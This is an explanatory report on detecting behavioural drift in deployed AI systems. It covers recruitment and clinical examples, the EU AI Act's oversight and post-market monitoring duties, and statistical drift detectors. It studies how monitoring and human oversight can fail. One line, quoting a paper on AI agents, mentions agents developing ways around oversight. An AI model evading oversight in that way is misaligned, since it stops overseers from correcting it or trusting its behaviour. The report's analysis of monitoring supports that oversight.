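# Can Human Overseers Detect Behavioural Drift in Adaptive AI Systems?

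## What behavioural drift is and who is supposed to notice it

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in what a deployed AI system does, compared with its behaviour when it was assessed. Tests before release are now common, but they describe a system at one moment and mostly under controlled conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives drift as one reason to measure AI systems again once they are in use. It also lists detecting drift among the problems practitioners have yet to solve.

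The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, relies on two parties to notice such change in high-risk systems. The provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, must keep collecting and analysing data on how the system performs in use (post-market monitoring, Article 72). The deployer, which uses the system, must assign overseers, who watch it and can override or stop it (Articles 14 and 26).

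For example, a company might buy a tool that reads job applications and scores each one from 0 to 100. A recruiter invites everyone who scores above 70. The provider tested the tool before selling it and found that equally qualified men and women received similar scores. A year later, women with the same qualifications as before score six points lower on average. The change was gradual, nobody decided on it, and no error message appeared. The recruiter, who is the overseer here, has looked at scores every working day of that year.

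### Three places where the change can come from

The tool itself may have changed since its release. Some systems keep learning from new data, and providers send out updates, sometimes to a component that the deployer never sees. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes between adaptation that the provider planned for, learning that continues after deployment, and "emergent" drift that nobody designed. It treats emergent drift as the hardest for regulators.

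A system can also change through what it stores, while the underlying model stays the same. *From Personalization to Prejudice* (Gharat, Agrawal and Patro, 2025) describes a recruitment agent that used OpenAI's large language model GPT-4.1 and a memory of the candidates a simulated recruiter had previously shortlisted. In one experiment, the agent reordered a balanced list of ten men and ten women, and the researchers weighted each position by how much attention readers tend to give it. Women's share of that attention was just under half before the reordering. Afterwards it was 42% where the recruiter had previously chosen men, and 60% where the recruiter had chosen women. The experiment compared agents with different memories and did not follow one agent over months, so it shows that stored choices can shift a ranking but not how quickly this would happen in an office.

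The world may have changed instead. A frozen model, one that nobody retrains or updates, applies the same rule to an application in December as it did in January. It can drift in effect all the same, because different applications arrive, or because the same application has come to mean something else. Statisticians write X for what a system receives and Y for the correct answer, here whether the applicant would do the job well. The whole stream of cases then has a distribution with two factors:

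P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

A change in P(X) alone is covariate shift: more applicants from another industry, say, with the link between application and ability intact. *CaDrift* (2026) gives the example of a car seen in different weather, where the pictures change but what counts as a car does not. A change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and correct answers, is concept drift. (Usage varies. Many researchers call any change in the joint distribution concept drift, and reserve "real drift" for a change in P(Y|X).)

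Hiring provides a clear recent case of concept drift. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a large online labour platform. Before language models were in wide use, an application closely tailored to the job was a sign of effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Employers valued tailoring, and a worker whose application was one standard deviation more tailored had the same gain in hiring chances as one who bid $26 less. Once language models let anyone produce a tailored application in seconds, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. The study was about employers, but a ranking tool trained on the earlier applications would have learned to reward tailoring too, and would have kept rewarding it after it stopped predicting completion.

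The effect can be larger for some groups than for others. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on surgical cases from 2013 at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, froze them, and checked them every quarter against patient outcomes from 2014 to 2023. The full data covered 1.7 million cases. One model predicted pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. In 2013 it was slightly more accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Over the following decade its accuracy fell for both groups, but further for Black patients, and the gap between the groups grew. The study is exploratory and tested many trends at once, so the size of any single gap deserves some caution. It is still good evidence that a model can come to serve one group worse even when nobody has changed the model.

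Finally, users may change how they use the tool, so a score can gain influence over people's prospects without any change to its formula. A recruiter who read the whole list in the first month may read only the top ten by the sixth, and a small difference in rank then decides who gets an interview. Something similar happened on Freelancer.com after the platform launched its own AI tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between how closely a letter was tailored to the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 52%. Employers turned to other signs, above all the platform's reputation score, which also sets the default order of applications. The correlation between that score and callbacks rose by 22%.

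These sources of drift can occur together. On Freelancer.com, applicants changed what they sent, the meaning of what they sent changed, and employers changed what they looked at, all within a few months. An overseer who sees only the result will struggle to tell the causes apart, and different parties tend to hold the evidence for each. The provider knows whether it shipped an update. The deployer is better placed to know that its advertisements now reach different people, or that its recruiters have stopped reading past the first page.

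### Abrupt, gradual and incremental change

Drift also varies in pace. In abrupt drift, one pattern replaces another at a single point, as when a provider installs a new version overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while, and a growing share of cases follows the new one. In incremental drift, a single pattern changes a little at every step. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes gradual drift as involving two distinct data-generating processes that coexist, and incremental drift as involving a single process whose parameters keep shifting slightly. Old patterns can also return, as seasonal ones do.

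In everyday speech both of the slow kinds of drift are "gradual", but they look different to an overseer. If one application in twenty is already scored under a new, harsher pattern, some of those scores may be startlingly low, and an attentive recruiter might notice one. The ranking tool in the example drifts incrementally instead. Every woman's score falls by half a point a month, or six points in a year, so no single application stands out. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey of methods for learning from continuous data, makes the same point about software: incremental drift is so slow that changes between data points during the transition are very hard to detect.

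### Labels, and why they come late

The most direct way to find out whether a system has become worse is to compare its outputs with the correct answers, which researchers call labels. For the pneumonia model, the label was whether the patient developed pneumonia within 30 days. Each label took a month to arrive, so Davis and colleagues had to leave out operations from the last quarter of 2023 to allow time for the outcomes. This wait between an output and its label is called the label delay.

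In hiring, the delay is far longer. It may take half a year or more to learn whether someone does a job well, and the company learns this only about the people it hired. Most applicants whom the tool placed too low never receive a label, though they are the people the drift in the example harms.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) explains that monitoring errors directly becomes impractical when labels arrive late. The alternative is to monitor what is available immediately, such as the mix of inputs or the spread of the system's scores, and treat changes as a hint of trouble. That can work for covariate shift, which is visible in the inputs, but detecting concept drift typically requires labels. In the Freelancer.com case, a tool's scores might have gradually risen as letters improved, and a monitor could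 have detected that, but only data on completed jobs would have shown that a high score had lost its meaning.

### One case at a time, or many together

An overseer can check outputs one by one (case-level review), or people and software can examine many outputs together over time (system-level monitoring). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a general framework for human oversight. The framework, which grew out of a multidisciplinary seminar, has at least three layers. Real-time oversight corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at aggregate behaviour and can lead to recalibration, retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

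Their worked example of this division is a radiology AI tool that analyses CT scans of the head, marks suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. The radiologist who reads a scan compares the tool's output with the image and the patient's history, and overrides it if it looks wrong. Senior radiologists and clinical safety staff review alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports and changes after a software update, either weekly or monthly, or when something has gone wrong. Gaube and colleagues give this second group the task of finding risks that are "not visible at the individual case level", such as a systematic bias against certain patients.

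The ranking tool shows how a risk can be invisible in that way. Suppose that women's scores are normally distributed, with an initial average of 65 and a standard deviation of 15. About 37 in 100 women then pass the threshold of 70. After a year of losing half a point a month, the average is 59 and about 23 in 100 pass, so more than a third of the invitations have been lost. A recruiter who opens one application sees a score of 66 where the tool would once have given 72, and both are reasonable scores for a decent application. Because applicants differ from one another by far more than six points, and the recruiter never sees the score that the same person would have received a year earlier, every judgement that a score is plausible can be correct by any standard available to the recruiter.

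A decline is easier to detect in the average score. If 400 women apply each month, chance alone moves their average by roughly three quarters of a point. A drop of six points is far larger than that, but a drop of half a point is not, so a monitor that compares each month only with the previous one could miss the whole decline. It has to compare each month with the original assessment. Even a clear fall doesn't show the cause, because the later applicants might really have been less qualified. Finding out requires labels, or rerunning a fixed set of test applications through the tool.

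System-level monitoring can also fail, because a monitor that does not break down performance by group will not find a change that affects only one group. Davis and colleagues also ran a version of their models with an automatic drift detector, which tracked performance across all patients and prompted corrections. The pneumonia model was recalibrated four times in ten years. Its performance improved for both Black and White patients, but the accuracy gap that had opened between them remained.

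People working case by case can notice some changes. Employers in Cui and colleagues' study could not see which cover letters came from the AI tool, yet they began to discount tailored letters within the first month. Experienced employers did so more strongly, perhaps because they knew what applications used to look like. But that change happened almost at once, in a year of heavy press coverage of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence that people would notice an unannounced drift of half a point a month.

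### From a change in the data to someone who acts

The question of whether overseers can detect drift has three parts, and oversight can fail at any of them. Gaube and colleagues list preconditions for monitoring and intervention that divide into the same three parts.

Someone can notice the change only if the relevant information exists and reaches them in time. If the company does not record applicants' sex, or keeps no scores from the first month, even a diligent recruiter cannot find the change in the data.

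Noticing drift requires a person to see the signal and interpret it correctly, and it depends on their attention, training and existing beliefs about the tool. They may never read the chart that shows the decline, or they may attribute the decline to a weak year for applicants.

Dividing oversight between people can make it harder to act before harm is done. Gaube and colleagues also applied their framework to hiring, with a manager who checks individual applicants and a technician who watches for shifts in ratings between subgroups. Writing down these roles revealed a risk that neither would take responsibility. The manager can disregard a score, while the technician can stop the scoring module. Rao and colleagues still list who should do the monitoring as an open question in the field.

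Delay at any of these points does harm, and with incremental drift the harm grows faster over time. On the figures above, about 100 women who would previously have been invited have missed an invitation by the end of the sixth month, and about 370 by the end of the twelfth.

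## What the EU AI Act requires deployers and providers to monitor

Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment among the uses that make an AI system high-risk, so the ranking tool from the example falls under the Act's monitoring rules. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended those rules in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new text, shows that the wording of the duties stayed largely the same but the dates on which they apply changed.

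The duties depend on one another. The provider designs a system that people can oversee and writes instructions for its use. The deployer monitors the system according to those instructions and reports back. The provider combines these reports with other data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. A weakness in an early step therefore affects the later ones. For example, a deployer with vague instructions will have little to report.

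### What overseers must be able to do, and what deployers must do

Article 14(4)(a) is the provision closest to drift. It requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, with a view to detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A recruiter who overlooks a year-long decline has therefore not breached Article 14, but the provider may have if the tool shows one score at a time and offers no way to see averages. That reading is open to argument, because Article 14 does not distinguish between reviewing individual cases and monitoring the system as a whole, and most of the other abilities it lists, such as correctly interpreting an output or overriding it, suit a person looking at one output at a time.

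Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. As far as the deployer controls the input data, it must also make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's intended purpose (Article 26(4)). For example, a company that starts to advertise in a new industry should ask whether the tool suits its new applicants. This duty is relevant to covariate shift, but no similar duty covers concept drift.

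The central duty is in Article 26(5), which requires deployers to monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator).

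To suspend a system, a deployer needs only a reason to consider that there may be a risk, not proof of harm. But Article 26(5) does not oblige it to look for risks beyond what the instructions require. In the example, a chart showing that women's average scores were falling would give the company grounds to suspend the tool. If the instructions don't mention such a chart and the company never draws one, it has probably still complied with Article 26(5).

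Much therefore depends on the provider's instructions. Article 13(3) sets their minimum contents, which include the expected level of accuracy and the metrics behind it, foreseeable circumstances that could change that level, the oversight measures, and any necessary maintenance and its frequency. The instructions must cover performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". A careful provider could use these headings to tell the company to compare men's and women's average scores each month with the averages from the original test. But a provider that gave one overall accuracy figure and told recruiters to use their judgement might also comply, at least until a standard or a regulator requires more.

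Comparison over time also requires records. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, partly so that deployers can monitor them and providers can carry out post-market monitoring. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 12 specifies what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For other systems, it states the purposes of logging and lets the provider choose what data to record. A company that deleted its logs after six months could see the average fall from 62 to 59 but would miss the first half of the year-long decline, from 65 to 62.

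The amendment did not change any of this. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online version of the article's text before the amendment, has the same wording as Osborne Clarke's comparison.

### What providers must collect

Article 72 places a broader duty on the provider. Its post-market monitoring system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 72*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, retains this wording. The provider therefore cannot just wait for complaints or look at whatever data happens to arrive. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Where relevant, it must also cover interaction with other AI systems, which for the ranking tool could include the language models that applicants use to write their letters.

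The data is meant to let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with Articles 8 to 15. Article 15(1) calls for an appropriate level of accuracy and for consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare that level of accuracy in the instructions. The provider chooses the declared figure, which is the closest thing in the Act to a baseline for measuring drift.

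If a provider has reason to consider that its system no longer conforms to the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and inform deployers. These duties apply whatever the cause, so they would cover even a frozen model such as Davis and colleagues' pneumonia model.

The monitoring system follows a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. For recruitment tools and most other uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself (Article 43(2)), so no outside body examines that documentation before the AI system goes on sale. The assessment includes a check that the provider's post-market monitoring matches the documentation. Regulators can ask for the plan later.

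### Serious incidents

Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The last category matters most for the ranking tool because EU law prohibits sex discrimination in access to employment. A tool that lowers women's scores without justification could therefore cause a serious incident even without an injury or breakdown.

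The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. This falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

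All of these periods start when someone becomes aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities identify potentially harmful patterns. It can do that when several deployers each report an event they recognised as harmful, but a decline of half a point a month that nobody has noticed does not start the 15-day period.

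### Banks and law enforcement

Financial institutions follow partly different rules. A bank that uses a high-risk system to score borrowers counts as meeting its monitoring duty under Article 26(5) if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so how closely it watches for drift depends on those rules. A bank that develops such a system gets less relief, because under Article 17(4) complying with those rules does not satisfy the requirements for post-market monitoring or incident reporting. It may still build post-market monitoring into its existing arrangements if the level of protection is equivalent. Makers of medical devices and some other regulated products have a similar option.

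The exception for law enforcement excludes "sensitive operational data" from both the deployer's duty in Article 26(5) and the provider's in Article 72. This means data on the prevention, detection, investigation or prosecution of crimes, where disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The police may have good reasons to withhold such data, but without it a provider may be unable to tell whether its system has become less accurate in live investigations, in which case only the police force could find out.

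### Systems that continue to learn

Recital 155 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes post-market monitoring as key to addressing, in a more efficient and timely way, the risks of systems that continue to "learn" after release. Recitals explain a law's purpose but create no duties, so a provider of a learning system has the same obligation under Article 72 as any other provider. The recital does support the view that proportionate monitoring means monitoring a system more closely if it keeps learning.

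Article 15(4) also regulates design. Developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, which the Act calls a feedback loop. Suppose that the ranking tool retrains itself every month on the recruiter's invitations, and that by chance it initially scores women slightly too low. The recruiter invites everyone above 70, so the next month's training data contain fewer invited women, and the tool learns to score women with the same qualifications even lower. The recruiter has merely followed the scores, but the retraining uses the invitations as if they independently confirmed those scores.

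It is less certain whether Article 15(4) covers a system that changes through stored memory. The recruitment agent that Gharat and colleagues tested kept the same underlying model, but a record of earlier shortlists shifted its rankings. In ordinary language, that agent had learned. A provider could argue that "learning" in AI means changing a model's parameters, and the Act does not define the word. The rule's purpose supports the broader reading, since past outputs can influence future inputs through memory as well as through retraining.

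### When a changed system counts as a new one

A conformity assessment describes a system as it was at the time, so the Act uses the concept of a substantial modification to identify later changes that make the assessment obsolete. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or modifies its intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the modified system stays in use with its current deployer. Whoever makes the modification takes on the provider's obligations (Article 25), so a company that retrained a purchased ranking tool on its own past hires could become a provider without intending to.

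Article 43(4) contains an exception for learning systems, which would need constant reassessment if every adjustment counted as a substantial modification. Changes to a learning system "and its performance" are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Changes in performance must therefore be predetermined too, and a statement that the tool will keep learning from recruiters' choices hardly does that. To rely on the exception, a provider would probably have to set limits, such as keeping the gap between men's and women's average scores below one point, and explain how it keeps the tool within them.

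*AI Agents Under EU Law* applies these rules to three kinds of change in AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps with little human involvement. Anticipated adaptive behaviour, such as choosing from a documented list of software tools or using information from earlier in the same session, is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks. Continuous learning, which alters the model's parameters, may be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment covered it. The third kind, emergent drift, includes finding new ways to use tools, building up memory across sessions until the agent's behaviour shifts, and developing ways around oversight.

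Emergent drift is hard to regulate because a provider must be able to measure it to apply the legal test. A provider that cannot tell normal variation from a lasting shift cannot decide whether its agent is still the system it assessed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that providers save dated versions of an agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour continuously with the conformity assessment, and set thresholds that trigger a reassessment. It concludes that providers cannot lawfully place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. No court or regulator has endorsed that conclusion, and the paper appeared in April 2026, before the amendment postponed the requirements that support it. The argument should become relevant again when those requirements apply, since a provider will have to be able to show that its system performs consistently.

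The paper also compares the Act with the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on EU product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a software change is substantial if three conditions are met: it alters the product's functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate, it creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and someone then makes the modified product available or puts it into service. This test suits discrete updates but is difficult to apply to a system that changes a little every day, because each day's change may raise the risk too little to count as substantial.

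The different sources of drift in the ranking tool would probably fare as follows under Articles 3(23) and 43(4):

| What happens to the tool | Did the provider foresee it? | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| It retrains on new data within limits that the provider tested and documented | Yes | No |
| It retrains without such limits, and women's scores fall | No | Yes, if the change affects compliance |
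| Its memory of past shortlists shifts its rankings | Depends on the documentation | Unclear |
| The model stays frozen while applicants or their letters change | Not applicable | Probably not, because the system itself has not changed |

The legal concept requires "a change to an AI system", so it does not cover the frozen model. If only the world has changed, the provider may have to correct or withdraw the tool, but it is still legally the same tool. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a stricter test, derived from the philosophy of artefacts. A system remains the same over time only if it keeps the same technical function, the same commitments about how it should perform (on accuracy and fairness, for instance), and the same level of success in meeting them. By that test, the pneumonia model would have become a different system once its performance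 had clearly fallen, even though its code had not changed.

Ferrario's main example is a hospital triage system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After a respiratory disease outbreak, the provider retrains it every night for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists the system is the same. Clinicians find the new explanations useless and want a full reassessment. On Ferrario's account, the clinicians are right unless the provider had determined the changes beforehand. The additions altered what the system was committed to, even though its accuracy remained stable.

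To make the test usable, Ferrario suggests combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other dimensions into one overall level, such as high, medium or low. Providers would not have to act on small fluctuations within a level, but would consider a new assessment if the system dropped to a lower one. Ferrario would also tolerate a temporary decline in one dimension while the others remain high, so a slow decline in women's scores, as in the example, could stay hidden for months if the tool became faster or more accurate overall. A minimum level for each group would reduce this risk. Ferrario presents the proposal as a conceptual aid, not a validated procedure, and leaves the weights to be justified case by case.

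In Ferrario's example, the provider has licensed the triage system to twelve institutions. If one of them discovers drift, the other eleven need to know whether they have the same system and therefore the same problem. Ferrario argues that the Act offers no criterion for deciding this for stand-alone high-risk systems. Copies that learn locally or keep their own memories can diverge, so finding no drift at one deployer may reveal little about another.

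### Later dates, missing standards and draft guidance

The amended Article 113 postpones the requirements for high-risk systems and the main duties of providers and deployers. These now apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 14, 15 and 26. Articles 43, 72 and 73 are outside those sections, so on a literal reading they have applied since 2 August 2026. They have little practical effect so far, because the postponement covers both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements against which a provider would evaluate its monitoring data.

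Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the company in the example bought its tool in 2027, and the tool drifted in 2028 because applicants had changed while its design had not, neither the company nor the provider would have had a duty under the Act to monitor it.

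The amendment also weakened the help that providers can expect with their monitoring plans. The old Article 72(3) obliged the Commission to adopt a binding implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template for the plan and a list of the elements it must include. The new version replaces this with non-binding guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. That leaves providers of recruitment tools three months between the deadline for the guidance and the start of their duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gained time. This is a fair description of Article 26, which did not change, but the loss of the binding list in Article 72(3) is a real change.

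Harmonised standards could supply such detail. These are technical standards that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, the law presumes that a system following that standard meets the requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026. That standard covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures of organisations that provide AI systems. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, its draft included post-market monitoring among those procedures.

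The standards most relevant to overseers are still in development. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists separate drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight. The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to members for comment in May 2026, as did CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) introduced an exceptional procedure to speed up delayed drafts. Under this procedure, if members respond positively, CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote and address the comments in the next version. If they use it for the logging draft, useful suggestions about what logs should contain may have to wait for the second edition.

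Guidance on serious incidents is late too. Article 73 set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission didn't publish a draft until that September. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025) reported that companies could comment until 7 November and that the Commission expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The final version does not appear to have been published yet.

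### What the text leaves open

The Act does not name a metric for drift, so the provider chooses its own performance measures and explains in the technical documentation why they are appropriate. For the ranking tool, it could choose the share of applicants who do well once hired, the agreement between the tool and experienced recruiters, or the gap in scores between equally qualified men and women. One measure can improve while another worsens, and only the score gap would directly reveal the decline in the example.

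The Act doesn't set a threshold for substantial change either. A change is substantial if it "affects" compliance, and compliance requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Ferrario points out that the Act refers to high levels of trustworthiness without quantifying them. The Act also doesn't specify how often anyone must check a system. A weekly calculation would fit the words "systematically" and "throughout their lifetime", and an annual one might fit them for a low-volume system.

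The Act sets no single number or interval because none would suit all the systems that the same articles govern, which include border-control systems, exam graders and credit scores. EU product law usually states general requirements and leaves the detail to standards. Until those standards exist, each provider of a recruitment tool chooses the measure, the limit and the schedule, and then assesses its own compliance against them.

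The most consequential gap is that no provision expressly obliges deployers to collect labels or pass them to the provider. The provider needs labels to check whether the tool still meets its declared accuracy, but in hiring the deployer has them, in its records of how new employees perform. Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant", and Article 72(2) refers to data that "may be provided by deployers". The logs record what the tool did, but usually not how the people it recommended performed once hired. A provider can close part of the gap by requiring deployers to collect outcomes, either in its instructions, which Article 26(1) obliges them to follow, or in the contract.

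## What statistical methods can detect, and how fast

Even if the company records how its new employees perform and passes these labels to the provider, someone still has to decide when a run of poor results is more than bad luck. A tool that is wrong in 5% of cases will occasionally make three mistakes in twenty, and a tool whose error rate has doubled to 10% can get twenty right in a row. A drift detector is a fixed rule for making this decision. It computes a number from recent cases and raises an alarm when the number crosses a threshold.

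Such a rule can raise a false alarm, which is an alarm when nothing has changed, or it can respond late to a real change. The time between the change and the alarm is the detection delay. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines both terms formally. A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, and a higher threshold does the opposite.

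### CUSUM: a running total of errors

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", dates from 1954 and is simple enough to work through by hand. The user chooses a normal error rate, p0, and a worse rate that the detector should catch, p1. Each checked case then changes a running sum:

- an error adds ln(p1/p0)
- a correct answer adds ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), which is a negative number

The sum never falls below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold, h.

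Each amount is the logarithm of the result's probability at the worse rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. With p0 = 5% and p1 = 10%, an error is twice as likely at the worse rate, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693. A correct answer is slightly less likely (90% against 95%), so it subtracts 0.054, and about 13 correct answers cancel one error. Without the floor at zero, a long good period would push the total below zero, which could hide later errors.

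If h = 5 and the error rate jumps to 10%, the sum rises by an average of 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054, or about 0.021, per case. At that pace, it would take roughly 240 cases to reach 5. The exact average is closer to 205 cases because the floor limits how far the sum can fall.

A smaller deterioration is much harder to detect. At an error rate of 7%, the sum changes by an average of about −0.002 per case, so it does not tend to rise. A chance cluster of errors eventually triggers an alarm, but only after about 900 cases. Setting p1 to 7% makes the sum tend to rise at this error rate, but so slowly that it takes about 1,100 cases to reach 5.

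A higher h reduces false alarms but slows detection. With p1 back at 10% and h = 3, the detector catches the jump to 10% after about 110 cases on average, but it raises a false alarm about once every 1,200 cases while the error rate is still 5%. Raising h to 5 cuts false alarms to about one in 10,600 cases but nearly doubles the detection delay.

These figures assume a sudden jump. If the error rate instead climbs evenly from 5% to 10% over 1,000 cases, the sum starts to rise on average only when the rate passes 7.2%, after about 450 cases. By the same rough method, it reaches the alarm threshold of 5 after about 960 cases. Chance clusters of errors would usually trigger the alarm earlier, but it would still take several times as many cases as after a sudden jump.

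### DDM and ADWIN

CUSUM needs a normal error rate to start from, while two other popular detectors estimate it from the data. DDM (Drift Detection Method) tracks the running error rate and its lowest level so far. In its usual form, it issues a warning when the current rate is about two standard deviations above that minimum, and an alarm at three. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) stores recent results and repeatedly splits them into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and discards the older part.

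DDM and ADWIN both have difficulty with slow change. DDM averages over everything since its last reset, so a long run of correct outputs dilutes recent errors. ADWIN compares two parts of a window of recent data and works best when a change falls cleanly between them, which a slow drift never does. Both methods also need immediate labels showing whether each output was right. Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, point out that getting such labels can be expensive or impossible.

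The thresholds matter as much as the method. Lu and colleagues ran a detector from the same family on a dataset of airline flights. With its standard threshold, it raised 36 alarms, the model adapted after each one, and accuracy averaged 48.6%. They then let the threshold adjust after each alarm, running three versions of the model side by side to judge whether the alarm had been late, timely or false. This cut the alarms to three and raised accuracy to 58.3%. The comparison between versions also uses labels, so it does not help a company that is still waiting for them.

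### How many labelled cases it takes

A standard sample-size formula shows how much evidence a small change requires. To tell an error rate of p1 from a known rate of p0, the number of labelled cases needed is about

n = [ (1.645 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.842 × √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0) ]²

The constant 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

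Telling a 10% rate from a 5% rate takes about 150 cases. Telling 7% from 5% takes about 820, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. A company that hires five people a month and checks every hire would need two and a half years to collect 150 labels and more than 13 years to collect 820.

Checking after every case, and stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, reduces the second figure to about 500 cases on average if the rate really is 7%, which still takes more than eight years.

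Comparing two groups takes even more data, because both error rates have to be estimated. To detect that a tool is wrong about 7% of women and 5% of men, with the same chances of a false alarm or a missed difference, the company would need about 1,740 labelled cases from each group.

Scores are much easier to monitor. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15, detecting a two-point fall in women's average score takes about 350 applications, less than a month's supply in the earlier example. The large samples are needed to check whether the scores are still accurate.

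Repeating a test also makes a false alarm more likely. A company that runs a fresh test at the 5% significance level every month on a tool that has not changed has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Detectors such as CUSUM are designed for continuous use, and their users set the threshold to account for repeated checks.

All these counts start only when labels arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives examples of how long that takes. Card fraud typically comes to light after days or weeks, when customers report charges they did not make. Insurance claims can take months or years, and clinical outcomes can take years. A large card issuer may receive thousands of labels a day, so nearly all of its detection delay is spent waiting for them to arrive. The recruiter waits a long time and then receives very few labels.

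### The limit of monitoring without labels

Monitoring the inputs and scores, as described earlier, avoids the wait for labels, but a short proof shows that it cannot detect one kind of change.

Let f be a model that is never updated. A label-free monitor computes some statistic T from the inputs X₁, …, Xₙ and the outputs f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ). Because f is fixed, the inputs determine the outputs, so T is a function of the inputs alone and its distribution depends only on the input distribution, P(X). If P(Y|X), the distribution of true labels given inputs, changes while P(X) stays the same, the distribution of T does not change. An alarm based on T is then as likely to go off after the change as before it, so its chance of detecting the change equals its false alarm rate.

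Adding more statistics doesn't help, because any combination of them is still a function of the inputs. If the outputs are also randomized, that doesn't help either, as long as the randomness is unrelated to the correct answers.

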